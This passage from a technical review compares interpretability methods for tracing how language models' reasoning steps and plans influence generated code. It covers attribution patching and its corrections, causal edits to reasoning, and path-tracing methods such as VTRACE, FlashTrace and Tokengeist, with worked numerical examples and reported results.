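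The linear estimate can also be far too small when a component's effects nearly cancel. For example, a component might raise the preference for `reverse=True` by 2.0 through its immediate contribution to the output and lower it by 1.9 through a later layer, for a total of 0.1. If the linear estimate of the negative part is 5% too large, that part becomes −1.995 and the estimated total falls to 0.005. Kramár and colleagues call the two parts direct and indirect effects, but both belong to the direct effect of a reasoning step as defined earlier, because neither passes through other generated text.

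AtP* disrupts this cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then sums the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer behind the negative part leaves an estimate of 2.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and the other ten estimates remain at 0.005. The result is 2.05/11, or about 0.19, which is nearly twice the true effect but large enough for the analyst to notice the component. Because GradDrop uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the component favours `reverse=True` or opposes it.

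Kramár and colleagues use the scores to choose what to patch. They start with the component that has the highest estimate, measure its true effect with activation patching, and work down the list. This removes false positives. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of any effects they have missed.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate how far a linear estimate is likely to be wrong without running the patch. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which uses H, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation:

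corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The added term represents curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along the path from a to a′. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score:

score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A high score means that the estimate is unreliable. Computing the score takes one extra backward pass and doesn't require the whole matrix H.

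For the sigmoid at 4, the second derivative is −0.0170 and δ² is 64, so the added term, half their product, is about −0.54. The score is 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use to flag estimates. The corrected estimate is −0.69, which is much closer to the true change of −0.96 but still too small in magnitude.

Dividing the move into smaller steps and recomputing the derivatives at each one can improve the estimate. With two steps the estimate overshoots, at −1.21, and with five it is −0.98. Zhang and Wang show that, for a sufficiently smooth output, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

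The reliability score can also miss a large error. If the activation moves from 0 to 8, the slope at the start is 0.25 and the estimate is 2.0, four times the true change of 0.50. But the sigmoid has no curvature at 0, so the score is zero, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is accurate.

An activation affects the output through all the layers after it, and Zhang and Wang found that these layers matter more than the local curvature of the component itself, such as that of a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using only local curvature takes less computation, but corrections based on it had errors of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

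They tested the correction on sentences like the one about John and Mary, on factual statements, and on sentences in which a war must end in a later year than it began. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives some results for attention heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
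|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 3.5%. This 82% reduction is the largest in any model with at least 8 billion parameters. For factual statements, the same correction removed less than a tenth of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error.

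Such errors can distort a ranking. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the choice of name, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, so an analyst would have known to check it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

The score flags most bad estimates, but it also flags many good ones. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40% of 3,600 components in Pythia-410M, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest activation changes or the smallest true effects.

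None of these tasks involves code, and most of the tests change a single token. Replacing S3 with S3* changes at least two tokens. Larger edits to a plan would probably cause larger activation changes, which make a Taylor expansion less accurate.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

Another way to correct the estimates is to measure some of the errors directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the errors for many components on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. Its method, Guided-AP, runs activation patching on a small sample of components and adds the sample's median error to the estimates for the components it doesn't measure. It uses the rest of its budget to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly.

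In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer they tested. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so an analyst who wants only the main components of a link gains little from the correction. The sample also has to be representative. When they took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction nearly doubled the error on two of three tasks.

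Errors also recur across prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual statements, but increased it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the names task. A correction learned from other plans and programs could also increase the error.

### Line-level attribution graphs

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, use related methods to trace the computation behind each line of generated code and predict whether the line is correct. They build a graph for each line as follows:

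1. Replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the layer's output from a small number of active features. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise. An error term supplies whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
2. Hold attention and the model's normalization factors at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.
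3. Create a node for each input token, active feature, error term and likely next token. Connect them with edges weighted by how much each node contributes to a later one.
4. Remove the nodes that have little influence on the output.

He and colleagues then summarise each graph with numbers such as its count of active features, its density and the influence of its error terms. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the line is correct. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B-it's solutions to short programming tasks in Python, Java and C++. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++. The best of the comparison methods, which used output probabilities or simpler internal measures, reached 0.51, 0.58 and 0.59.

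At these scores, the classifier had to flag 78% of the correct Python lines to catch 95% of the incorrect ones. It also transferred poorly between languages. On Python, a classifier trained on Java reached 0.55 and one trained on C++ reached 0.53, both close to chance. On C++, the best transferred classifier scored 0.59, no better than the best comparison method, although He and colleagues describe the transfer as robust.

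The labels may also explain part of the result. GPT-4o labelled the lines and had instructions to mark every line after the first violation of the task as incorrect, so later lines are more likely to be labelled incorrect, whatever they contain. The number of active features probably also grows with the length of the text, so the classifier could have learned to recognise late lines. This might contribute to the rise in AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.92 as the Python programs grew from 10 to 30 lines.

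In one case, He and colleagues went beyond prediction. The model had written `high = mid` in a binary search, which can make the loop run forever. When they set an influential feature in the middle layers to zero, the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. This is good evidence that the feature affected that line, but it is a single example and doesn't identify the text that activated the feature.

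CodeCircuit hasn't linked code to a plan, because its prompts required the model to output only code. With a plan in the context, the words of S3 would become input nodes in the graph, and an analyst could add up the paths from "descending" to the comma in L5. The graph could then show what a head carried forward from S3. But it couldn't show why the head attended to S3 instead of S1, because it leaves out the match between queries and keys that set the attention weights.

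A graph with fixed attention can leave out a large part of a link. In the DeltaTrace example, a head's output rose by 1.6, and half of the rise came from an increase in its attention weight on "descending". The graph has no edges that explain that increase. If the name `unique_vals` in L5 directed the head to S3, the graph would not show that effect. Patching the head's query at that position with the query from a second run, in which the code uses a different name, could test this.

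## What does changing or removing a reasoning step show?

Activation patching compares runs on two versions of a plan and involves examining the model's internals. A simpler experiment is to change the plan and compare only the resulting code. If L5 changes when S3 does and nothing else differs, L5 depends on S3. The renaming test for variable names is a small edit of this kind. A change in L5 is stronger evidence of dependence than a match or an attention weight. But L5 can stay the same even if S3 influenced it, and an edit can change how the model arrives at the code.

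Experimenters change or remove a reasoning step in four main ways. They then either rescore the original code or have the model write new code, and this choice determines which effect they measure.

| Intervention on S3 | What happens to the code | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Rescore the original | Direct | A plan without S3 |
| Delete it | Generate new code | Total | A plan without S3 |
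| Mask all attention to it | Rescore the original | Direct | The same text, with S3 unreadable |
| Replace it with S3* | Rescore the original | Direct | S3* |
| Replace it with S3* | Generate new code | Total | S3* |
| Resample it and everything after it | Generate new code | Total | Whatever the model writes in place of S3 |

S3 is the last step of the plan, so only code comes after it. If the experimenter edits S1 but keeps S2 and S3, the new code shows only the influence of S1 that doesn't pass through those two steps. To measure the total effect of S1, the experimenter has to let the model rewrite S2 and S3 too.

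### Replacing S3 with S3*

If the model follows S3*, L5 and L6 both change but the program's answers don't, so the experimenter has to read the code. There are four possible outcomes:

| Sort in L5 | Index in L6 | Result for [4, 7, 7, 2] | Result for [4, 7, 7, 2, 1] | Lines that followed S3* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | 1 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Ascending | −2 | 4 | 4 | Both |
| Ascending | 1 | 4 | 2 | L5 only |
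| Descending | −2 | 4 | 2 | L6 only |

All four programs return 4 for the first list, because 4 is the middle of its three distinct values. The second list reveals the two programs that mix the old plan with the new one. For those two programs, the edit is evidence of a link from S3 to one line but not to the other.

Rescoring can detect weaker effects than regenerating the code can. Suppose the swap lowers the probability of the comma before `reverse=True` from 0.99 to 0.70. The target score would fall by about 0.35, but a model that always writes its most probable token would still produce the same L5. With random sampling, about 30% of the new programs would differ at that point, so the experimenter would need several runs from each plan to see the change.

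### Deleting S2

Deleting S2 alone will probably change nothing, because the prompt also asks for `None`. Deleting that request as well would show whether S2 could have produced L3 and L4. With invented probabilities for L3 and L4 together, the four combinations might be:

| Prompt asks for `None` | S2 in the plan | Probability of L3 and L4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Yes | No | 0.88 |
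| No | Yes | 0.85 |
| No | No | 0.10 |

Deleting S2 lowers the target score by 0.02 if the request stays in the prompt and by 2.14 if it doesn't. This is overdetermination. Either S2 or the request is enough on its own, so removing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. The small effect shows that the plan could have left out S2, but not that the model took nothing from it.

An experimenter can't test every combination of possible sources in a long trace, because even ten sources have 1,024 combinations. A more practical approach is to delete passages together only when they have the same content. In the Qwen3-32B run described earlier, for example, deleting an early note on method would probably change very little unless the experimenter also deleted the draft of the function.

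### Resampling a step

Bogdan and colleagues needed no hand-written edits for their mathematics experiments. They compared 100 continuations that kept a sentence with 100 that started just before it. In the second group the model often wrote nearly the same sentence again, which changes nothing. They therefore kept only the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning, judged by whether its embedding similarity to the original fell below the median for pairs in their data. The importance of a sentence S for a later sentence F is then:

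importance(S → F) = P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | a dissimilar sentence in place of S)

Suppose `reverse=True` appears in 95 of 100 programs that follow S3. The model resamples the step 100 times, and 40 of the new versions differ enough from the original to count. If 10 of those 40 lead to `reverse=True`, the step's importance is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. The 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.07. If only four versions had differed, the estimate would be nearly useless. Such a small number is likely when a model almost always plans the same way.

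The similarity rule would need to change for code, where comparing syntax trees would be safer. S3 and S3* share most of their words, so the rule could discard S3* as a rewording. Bogdan and colleagues also count F as present if a new sentence has an embedding similarity above 0.8 to it, so `sorted(unique_vals)` might count as an appearance of `sorted(unique_vals, reverse=True)`.

Their results show why the later text has to be free to change. When they stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations shifted the answer most. When they used resampling instead, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more, because earlier sentences had often already determined which calculations the model would do.

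In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started towards 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The expected accuracy fell over sentences 6 to 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 didn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the calculation yet. A step that chooses an algorithm could look unimportant for the same reason if the experimenter makes the model write the code before it has worked out the details.

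### Masking and removing steps

Bogdan and colleagues masked a sentence to find its direct effects. They measured the change at each later token by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ, then averaged its logarithm over each later sentence. In the same problem, masking sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck the 20-bit answer, strongly affected sentence 43, where it noted the conflict with 19, and sentence 66, where it explained the conflict.

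KL divergence covers the whole distribution, so in L5 it would register a step that moved probability from the closing bracket to `.copy()`, even if the comma's probability stayed the same. It is also never negative, so it wouldn't show whether S3 made the comma more or less likely.

The target score has neither problem. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use its average per token in a method called AttriCoT. They divide the prompt, reasoning and answer into units, remove units from the text and rescore the units that remain. They then fit a simple causal model for each unit t:

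average log P(unit t) ≈ constant + sum, over earlier units s, of weight(s, t) × present(s)

Here present(s) is 1 if unit s is in the text and 0 if it isn't, and weight(s, t) is the importance of s for t. Each forward pass scores every later unit at once, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units. If the prompt in the running example has two sentences, the prompt, plan and code together have 11 units, and AttriCoT needs 11 passes plus one for the original text. A trace of 144 sentences would take about 144 passes, plus a few for the question, far fewer than the 14,400 continuations that resampling needs.

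The default version removes one unit at a time. Without the optional penalty on large weights, the fitted weight for unit s is then exactly the drop in score when s is removed, so the causal model adds something only when several units are removed together. A second version also removes as many random pairs as there are units. With 11 units, it would test 11 of the 55 possible pairs, so it has a 20% chance of removing S2 and the request for `None` together. With 146 units, the chance for any given pair is about 1.4%. Even when it tests the right pair, AttriCoT has the same limitation as AT2, because its weights are additive.

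Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic problems, none of which required writing code. They removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of those before the target, and measured how far the target's log-probability fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better of two versions of Bogdan and colleagues' masking method. Asking a language model to rank the units gave much lower scores. However, the test favours AttriCoT because it performs the same operation that produced AttriCoT's weights.

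Removal also creates text that the model would rarely write. Without S2, a numbered plan jumps from 1 to 3. Without L2, L5 sorts a variable that doesn't exist, and L5's score may fall because the program no longer makes sense. Masking keeps the words in place but puts the model in a state that training never produced, a problem Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. Resampling avoids both problems because the model writes the replacement, but the experimenter can't choose which replacement to compare with the original.

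### Enough tokens to predict the code

Removal starts with the full text and takes something away. CodeQ, which Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, starts with nothing and adds tokens until the model predicts the same next token as before. For a target token, the search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Try adding each earlier token that isn't in the set, and compute the probability of the target from the set alone.
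3. Keep the token that gives the highest probability.
4. Repeat until the set is enough for the model to predict the target.

Finding a set of seven tokens in a 500-token context takes 3,479 such tests. In one example, the tokens that led a model to predict `else` included "if", "self", "context", an equals sign and a line break.

A set of tokens can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. Suppose the target is `None` in L4 and the search has already chosen `return`. Adding the `None` from S2 raises the target's probability to 0.85, and adding the one from the prompt instead would raise it to 0.84. The search adds the token from S2 and stops, leaving out the one from the prompt. Yet deleting S2 would change almost nothing, because the prompt's `None` would still be there. Khati and colleagues describe the chosen tokens as necessary to preserve the prediction, but the search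 never removes them from the full text to check. The search also doesn't guarantee the smallest set, because two tokens that help only in combination may each seem to have no effect when tried separately.

Ordinary code models haven't learned to predict from scattered tokens, so Khati and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on text with random words missing. The sets therefore explain the fine-tuned models, which may rely on different tokens from the originals. They used a 110-million-parameter model for Python completion and a 400-million-parameter model for Java tests, both very small by current standards. The prompts contained signatures, comments and code but no plan. For Python, the chosen tokens overlapped little with those that 37 people picked as responsible for the output (0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1), so human judgment is a poor guide to what this search will find, at least for that model.

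### Edits with one right response

A plan can lead to many correct programs, so it is hard to say exactly how the code should change when the plan is edited. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a model writes an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric or a checklist for verifying a claim, and then gives a decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. Flipping one rubric entry changes the total by a known amount, so the edited rubric has only one right grade.

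One study tested 12 instruction-tuned models on four benchmarks. A model passed the first check if its decision followed from the structure it had produced. It passed the stricter check if it also made the decision that followed from an edited version of that structure. On average, the pass rate was about 18 to 24 percentage points lower on the stricter check for three benchmarks and 7 points lower for the fourth, which used queries over tables.

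CRUXEval was the benchmark closest to programming. The model saw a short Python function and an input, wrote down the values of the variables step by step, and predicted the output. The experimenters then changed one of those values. Qwen3-235B fell from 74% on the first check to 16% on the stricter one, the largest drop in the study, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 60% to 43%. The function and its input were still in the prompt, so a capable model could compute the original output without the trace. A model's failure to update its answer after the edit therefore doesn't show that it had ignored the trace before the edit.

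Somov and colleagues also let eight of the models pass the edited structure to a tool that applied the rule for them. In most cases, this shrank the drop to less than 3 points. That suggests the models could use an edited structure when they only had to copy it, which is much easier than turning a plan into code. Telling the models to prioritize the structure over the original input had inconsistent effects. Training them on examples of following the edits worked better on some benchmarks, but it raised Qwen3-8B's result on the stricter CRUXEval check only from 30% to 37%.

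Models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error into a correct structure than one that corrected an incorrect one. But the corrections applied only to cases where the model had made a mistake, which were probably harder.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, found that a model's output depended more consistently on its reasoning steps when the task needed the intermediate results. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B to write out long multiplication and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. Then they replaced one intermediate number and let the model continue. In one case, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7 and had carried a 2. The next step was 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, so the model would write 5. When they changed the carry to 4, the sum became 67 and the model wrote 7, which changed the result from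 59451 to 59471. Later steps used whatever value the number held, as a program does with a variable.

The main exceptions were shortcuts. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 as the model multiplied 7967 by 1000, the next digit in the working changed but the product didn't. The model seems to have copied 7967 instead of assembling the product from its digits. They had trained the model on this exact form of reasoning, so a general model may follow its written reasoning less closely. In the running example, a habit of sorting in descending order could be a similar shortcut.

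### Corrupted plans

An experimenter can also insert an error into the plan and check whether the code repeats it. *Correct Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on training models to plan, makes small changes to reasoning about code that would be useful here, such as choosing the wrong algorithm, dropping an edge case or shifting an index by one. In the running example, S3 might say "index 2" instead of "index 1". Code that ends in `[2]` has followed the error, but `[1]` is harder to interpret because the model may have silently corrected the plan or never used the index in S3.

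In *Poison Valleys*, Skarich (2026) gave models two repair tasks in Python packages. One task was to add a batch operation to a queue stored on disk, and the other was to add a filter to a shortest-path search. Each prompt contained an explanation of the bug and a plan for fixing it, with a plausible misconception in the explanation, the plan, or both. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the share of programs that failed.

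| Task | Wrong explanation, correct plan | Correct explanation, wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 21.9% | 54.7% |
| Shortest path | 53.4% | 83.0% |

After Skarich balanced the mix of models and misconceptions, the wrong plan still raised the failure rate by 32.2 and 28.9 percentage points compared with the wrong explanation. How the programs failed is better evidence that the code followed the plan. One wrong plan for the queue called for setting each claimed item back to "ready" after a database error. The final state looks right, but another program can briefly read the items in the wrong state. Of 25 programs written from this plan, 92% failed only the checks for that kind of interference.

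Despite a wrong plan, 45% of the programs for the queue and 17% of those for the shortest path succeeded. Skarich had confirmed that a direct implementation of each misconception failed, so these programs probably departed from the plan. The experiment doesn't measure how often models followed a plan, corrected it openly or corrected it silently, and Skarich inspected only 12 programs by hand. The experimenter also supplied the plans. A model might treat a plan in the prompt as an instruction and be more willing to depart from one it wrote itself.

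Reasoning models often recover from errors in their own reasoning, although the evidence comes from mathematics, science and logic problems rather than code. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open-weight models on problems that all of them could solve. They inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text, then sampled eight continuations of each altered trace. In most settings, a majority of the continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem. Some kinds of irrelevant or misleading text more than tripled the length of the reasoning, an effect that an experimenter would miss by checking only the final answers.

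When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, accuracy fell and expressions of doubt such as "wait" became less common. A test of S3* should therefore include a paraphrase of S3. If the paraphrase changes L5 as often as S3* does, the change in sort direction may not be the cause.

### Edits that change the mechanism

Experiments on addition give the clearest evidence that an edit can disturb the process under study. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 256 sums of two three-digit numbers. They wrote out the reasoning in a fixed format, adding one part at a time, and then changed a number in one of the steps. The model's next result matched the altered number only 39.3% of the time on average. At the step where it only had to copy the finished sum, the model wrote the original answer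 about half the time.

They then let the model continue freely after the change and classified 60 continuations by hand. In 73.3% the model openly corrected the error, and in 3.3% it carried the error through to the answer. In another 13.3% it reasoned with the error but still gave the correct answer. In the remaining 10.0% it added an unnecessary step that made the altered number fit, such as turning 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325. Comparing the final answer with the last lines of reasoning would expose the cases where the model reasoned with the error but answered correctly, but not those where it added a step.

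These responses could mean that the model never depended on the altered step. But they could also mean that it normally does and switched to another source because of the error. To separate the two explanations, Kang and colleagues fixed the attention weights while the model processed an altered sum. They took the weights from other sums, either with or without an alteration, and studied one of the intermediate additions:

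| Attention weights | Results that matched the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| From altered sums | 14.7% |
| From unaltered sums | 73.3% |

With the attention weights from unaltered sums, the model used the altered number far more often. So the low figure in the first row seems to come largely from a shift in attention after the edit, and it probably understates how much the model relies on that number in an ordinary run. Replacing activations gave consistent evidence. Changes in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the altered result, while earlier ones left the model time to adjust and later ones came too late to change it.

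Earlier research had found that some attention heads act as backups when an experimenter disables others. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, one wrong number in the text was enough to cause the shift. However, fixing the attention weights is also artificial, so 73.3% doesn't measure normal dependence either. Simple addition also makes each step easy for the model to check, which may not be true of a design decision in a long program.

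For a plan, the experimenter can reduce this risk by substituting a valid alternative, which leaves the model no error to correct. S3* is a valid alternative to S3, whereas "index 2" conflicts with the task. If the code follows S3* but not "index 2", the model probably uses the step and corrected the index because of the task. If the code follows neither edit, the plan may have had no influence on the line, or the model's tendency to write its usual solution may have overridden the plan.

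## How can influence be followed when it passes through other text first?

The total effect of step S1 on line L5 doesn't show whether the influence passed through step S3 or line L2. A single attention or gradient score covers only direct effects. Path-tracing methods combine many of these scores to trace longer routes. They need no edits, but the way they combine the scores can change which step they identify as the source.

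### Why the nearest text gets the credit

In the Qwen3-32B run with 7,430 tokens of reasoning, the algorithm could have passed from an early note to a later restatement, then to the draft function, and then to the final program. Once the draft is in the text, the model can copy it, and the early note adds almost nothing to the probability of the final code. A one-step attribution method will therefore give the draft nearly all the credit, as name matching would, even if the algorithm came from the note.

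*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern on a single question that required following a variable's value through a long text. Qwen3-8B answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, the share of attribution that reached the prompt fell from 19% to 7%, and the share of the relevant prompt tokens among the top-scoring 10% fell from 26% to 9%.

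### Multiplying and adding scores

Suppose S1 contributes 0.1 to L5 directly and 0.6 to S3, and S3 contributes 0.7 to L5. Multiplying the scores along each route and adding the routes gives S1's total contribution:

0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52

A one-step method would rate S3 seven times as important as S1, but with both routes included, S1 has about three-quarters of S3's score. Influence also passes through the code, because L2 defines the variable that L5 sorts. The table adds invented scores for that route and for the prompt, and leaves out S2 for simplicity.

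| Receiving text | From the prompt | From S1 | From S3 | From L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | | |
| L2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | | |
| L5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The route through L2 adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which brings S1's total to 0.60. The totals overlap because S3's 0.7 includes the 0.42 that came from S1, so they aren't shares of a whole.

This arithmetic depends on several assumptions:

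- The scores are proportions, so that 0.6 × 0.7 means 60% of 70%. Multiplying one fall in log-probability by another has no such meaning.
- Influence is proportional. If S1 contributed half as much to S3, half as much would reach L5 by that route.
- Each single-link score leaves out indirect influence. Otherwise the sum counts some of it twice.
- There is no overdetermination. In fact L5 could get the name `unique_vals` from either S3 or L2.

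Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply the same arithmetic to a whole text with a method called CAGE. They describe it as a structured abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which hides any step that made the code less likely, and then rescales the scores entering each token or sentence so that they sum to one.

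The rescaling makes the result depend on which sources the analyst includes. If the table above had no column for the prompt, S1 would become the only source of S3 and L2, and its total contribution to L5 would rise from 0.60 to 1.00. If the analyst includes the prompt and treats it as the only source of S1, the prompt's total is 1.00 for L5 and every other line, since all routes lead back to the prompt. Yet the prompt doesn't determine whether the model sorts in descending or ascending order. For linking a plan to code, the useful figure is the total at each step, not where the trace ends.

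Without rescaling, the products can grow until one sentence swamps the others, and negative scores can flip signs along a path. Walker and Ewetz give examples of both. They also measured the effect of rescaling on 100 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen3-8B, using the RISE deletion metric, where lower is better. Without rescaling, RISE rose from 0.186 to 0.212 when the single-link scores came from removing sentences, but fell slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346, when they came from attention combined with integrated gradients. Rescaling therefore seems to matter much more for some scoring methods than for others.

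### VTRACE: summing every path

A source can also influence an answer through many weak paths. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that reasons about images. An officer's cap supported the answer through several words in the reasoning, including "wearing" and "badge". Among 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by its direct score, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by the sum over all paths.

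Their method, VTRACE, starts with a matrix W of direct scores between tokens and keeps only positive contributions. It divides every entry by the largest one to get Ŵ, then computes:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

Each entry of Ŵ² adds up all the two-link paths between a pair of tokens, Ŵ³ does the same for three-link paths, and so on. The sum ends because tokens can influence only later tokens. I is the identity matrix, and γ controls the weight given to longer paths.

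Dividing by the largest score can change the ranking. That score is 0.8 in the table above, so the division multiplies a one-link path by 1.25 but a two-link path by 1.56. With γ = 1, S1's total for L5 becomes 0.91 and S3's becomes 0.88, so S1 overtakes S3. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 0.26 and 0.44, and S3 leads again. An early decision can therefore rank above or below its later restatement depending on two scaling choices unrelated to the program.

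VTRACE's final score for a token multiplies its total outgoing influence by one plus its total incoming influence. This gives higher scores to tokens that receive a lot of influence and pass it on, so an analyst looking for where a decision began would do better to use R itself.

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six visual reasoning benchmarks, tracing responses back to images and prompt text, not programs back to plans. On MMStar, with image and text tokens ranked together, VTRACE had a RISE deletion score of 0.180, compared with 0.204 for FlashTrace, the best of the seven other methods. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of summing all paths, because VTRACE also computes the direct scores differently and rebalances image and text scores.

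### FlashTrace: passing scores back through the reasoning

FlashTrace, the method Pan and colleagues propose, follows only a few links back but keeps track of which words in the reasoning mattered. With invented percentages, it works like this:

1. Take the final answer as the target and score every earlier token. Suppose 20% of the total goes to the prompt and 80% to the reasoning.
2. Make the reasoning the new target, and weight each of its tokens by its score from the first pass.
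3. Score the earlier tokens again. Suppose 60% now goes to the prompt and 40% to the reasoning.
4. Multiply the second set of scores by 0.8 and add them to the first. The prompt's total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

The remaining 0.32 is still in the reasoning. Another pass would trace it further, but FlashTrace stops after one recursive pass by default. The weights in step 2 focus the second pass on the words that influenced the answer. If L5 was influenced mainly by "descending" in S3, the second pass would mostly trace where that word came from, not where "return index 1" did.

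FlashTrace scores a whole span at once by adding up the attention weights from all its tokens before doing the vector calculations, which take more compute. For a target of 5,000 tokens, this took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest comparison method took more than 38 minutes.

In one direct test on MoreHopQA, Pan and colleagues varied the number of recursive passes and found little difference in RISE and MAS, the two deletion metrics used for DeltaTrace.

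| Recursive passes | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

Pan and colleagues write that the first recursive pass significantly improves faithfulness, but here it lowered MAS by only 0.004 and slightly raised RISE. They attribute the decline after more passes to accumulating noise. Both metrics mask tokens in the prompt, so they don't test whether the method correctly traces influence through the reasoning.

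In one programming experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 133 Python exercises from the Aider benchmark, and FlashTrace linked its code to the instructions and starting code in the prompt. FlashTrace's RISE was 0.013, compared with 0.707 for a method that scores each output token separately. On mathematics problems, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.348 and 0.354. The exercises had no separate plan, so the experiment did not test plan-to-code links. FlashTrace's final scores also cover only the prompt. To link L5 to S1, an analyst would have to treat S1 as part of the input or keep the scores that each pass gives to the reasoning.

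### Tokengeist: tracing one turn at a time

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, trace statements back through conversations in which a model also calls external tools. Their method returns a graph of links instead of a total score for each source. It starts from a statement in one of the model's messages and proceeds as follows:

1. Score all earlier turns of the conversation with an existing attribution method and select the top three.
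2. Stop at any selected turn that came from the user or the system prompt.
3. Link a tool's result to the turn in which the model called the tool, and continue from there.
4. If the model wrote the turn, make the whole turn the new target and score the turns before it.
5. Repeat to a depth of up to eight links, then prune the weak ones.

In one conversation, an airline's agent told a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance would cover a full refund. One-step attribution gave the highest score to turn 27, which only confirmed the cancellation. Tokengeist traced the claim to turn 24, where the agent decided the customer was eligible, and from there to the health reason the customer gave in turn 23. It also traced an insurance record back to the user ID in turn 3.

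Tang and colleagues tested the method with four open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. They measured edge F1, which is 100 when the reported links exactly match the reference graph, and source recall, the share of original sources that the trace reaches. Recursion raised edge F1 by 23 to 44 points with average attention and AT2 as the underlying scorers. On TauBench, a set of simulated airline and retail conversations, recursion raised average source recall from 18% to 87%.

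These gains are large, but they don't show that the traces follow the model's computation. Language models produced the reference graphs, with some human checking. In the main TauBench test, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages, so the attention weights came from models that only read them. Recursion also helped when models traced messages they had written themselves. Even a scorer that compares only sentence meanings reached 76.5% source recall with recursion, up from 39.8%, although its edge F1 was only 14.7. A trace can therefore reach the right source through the wrong links, or without any information about what the model used.

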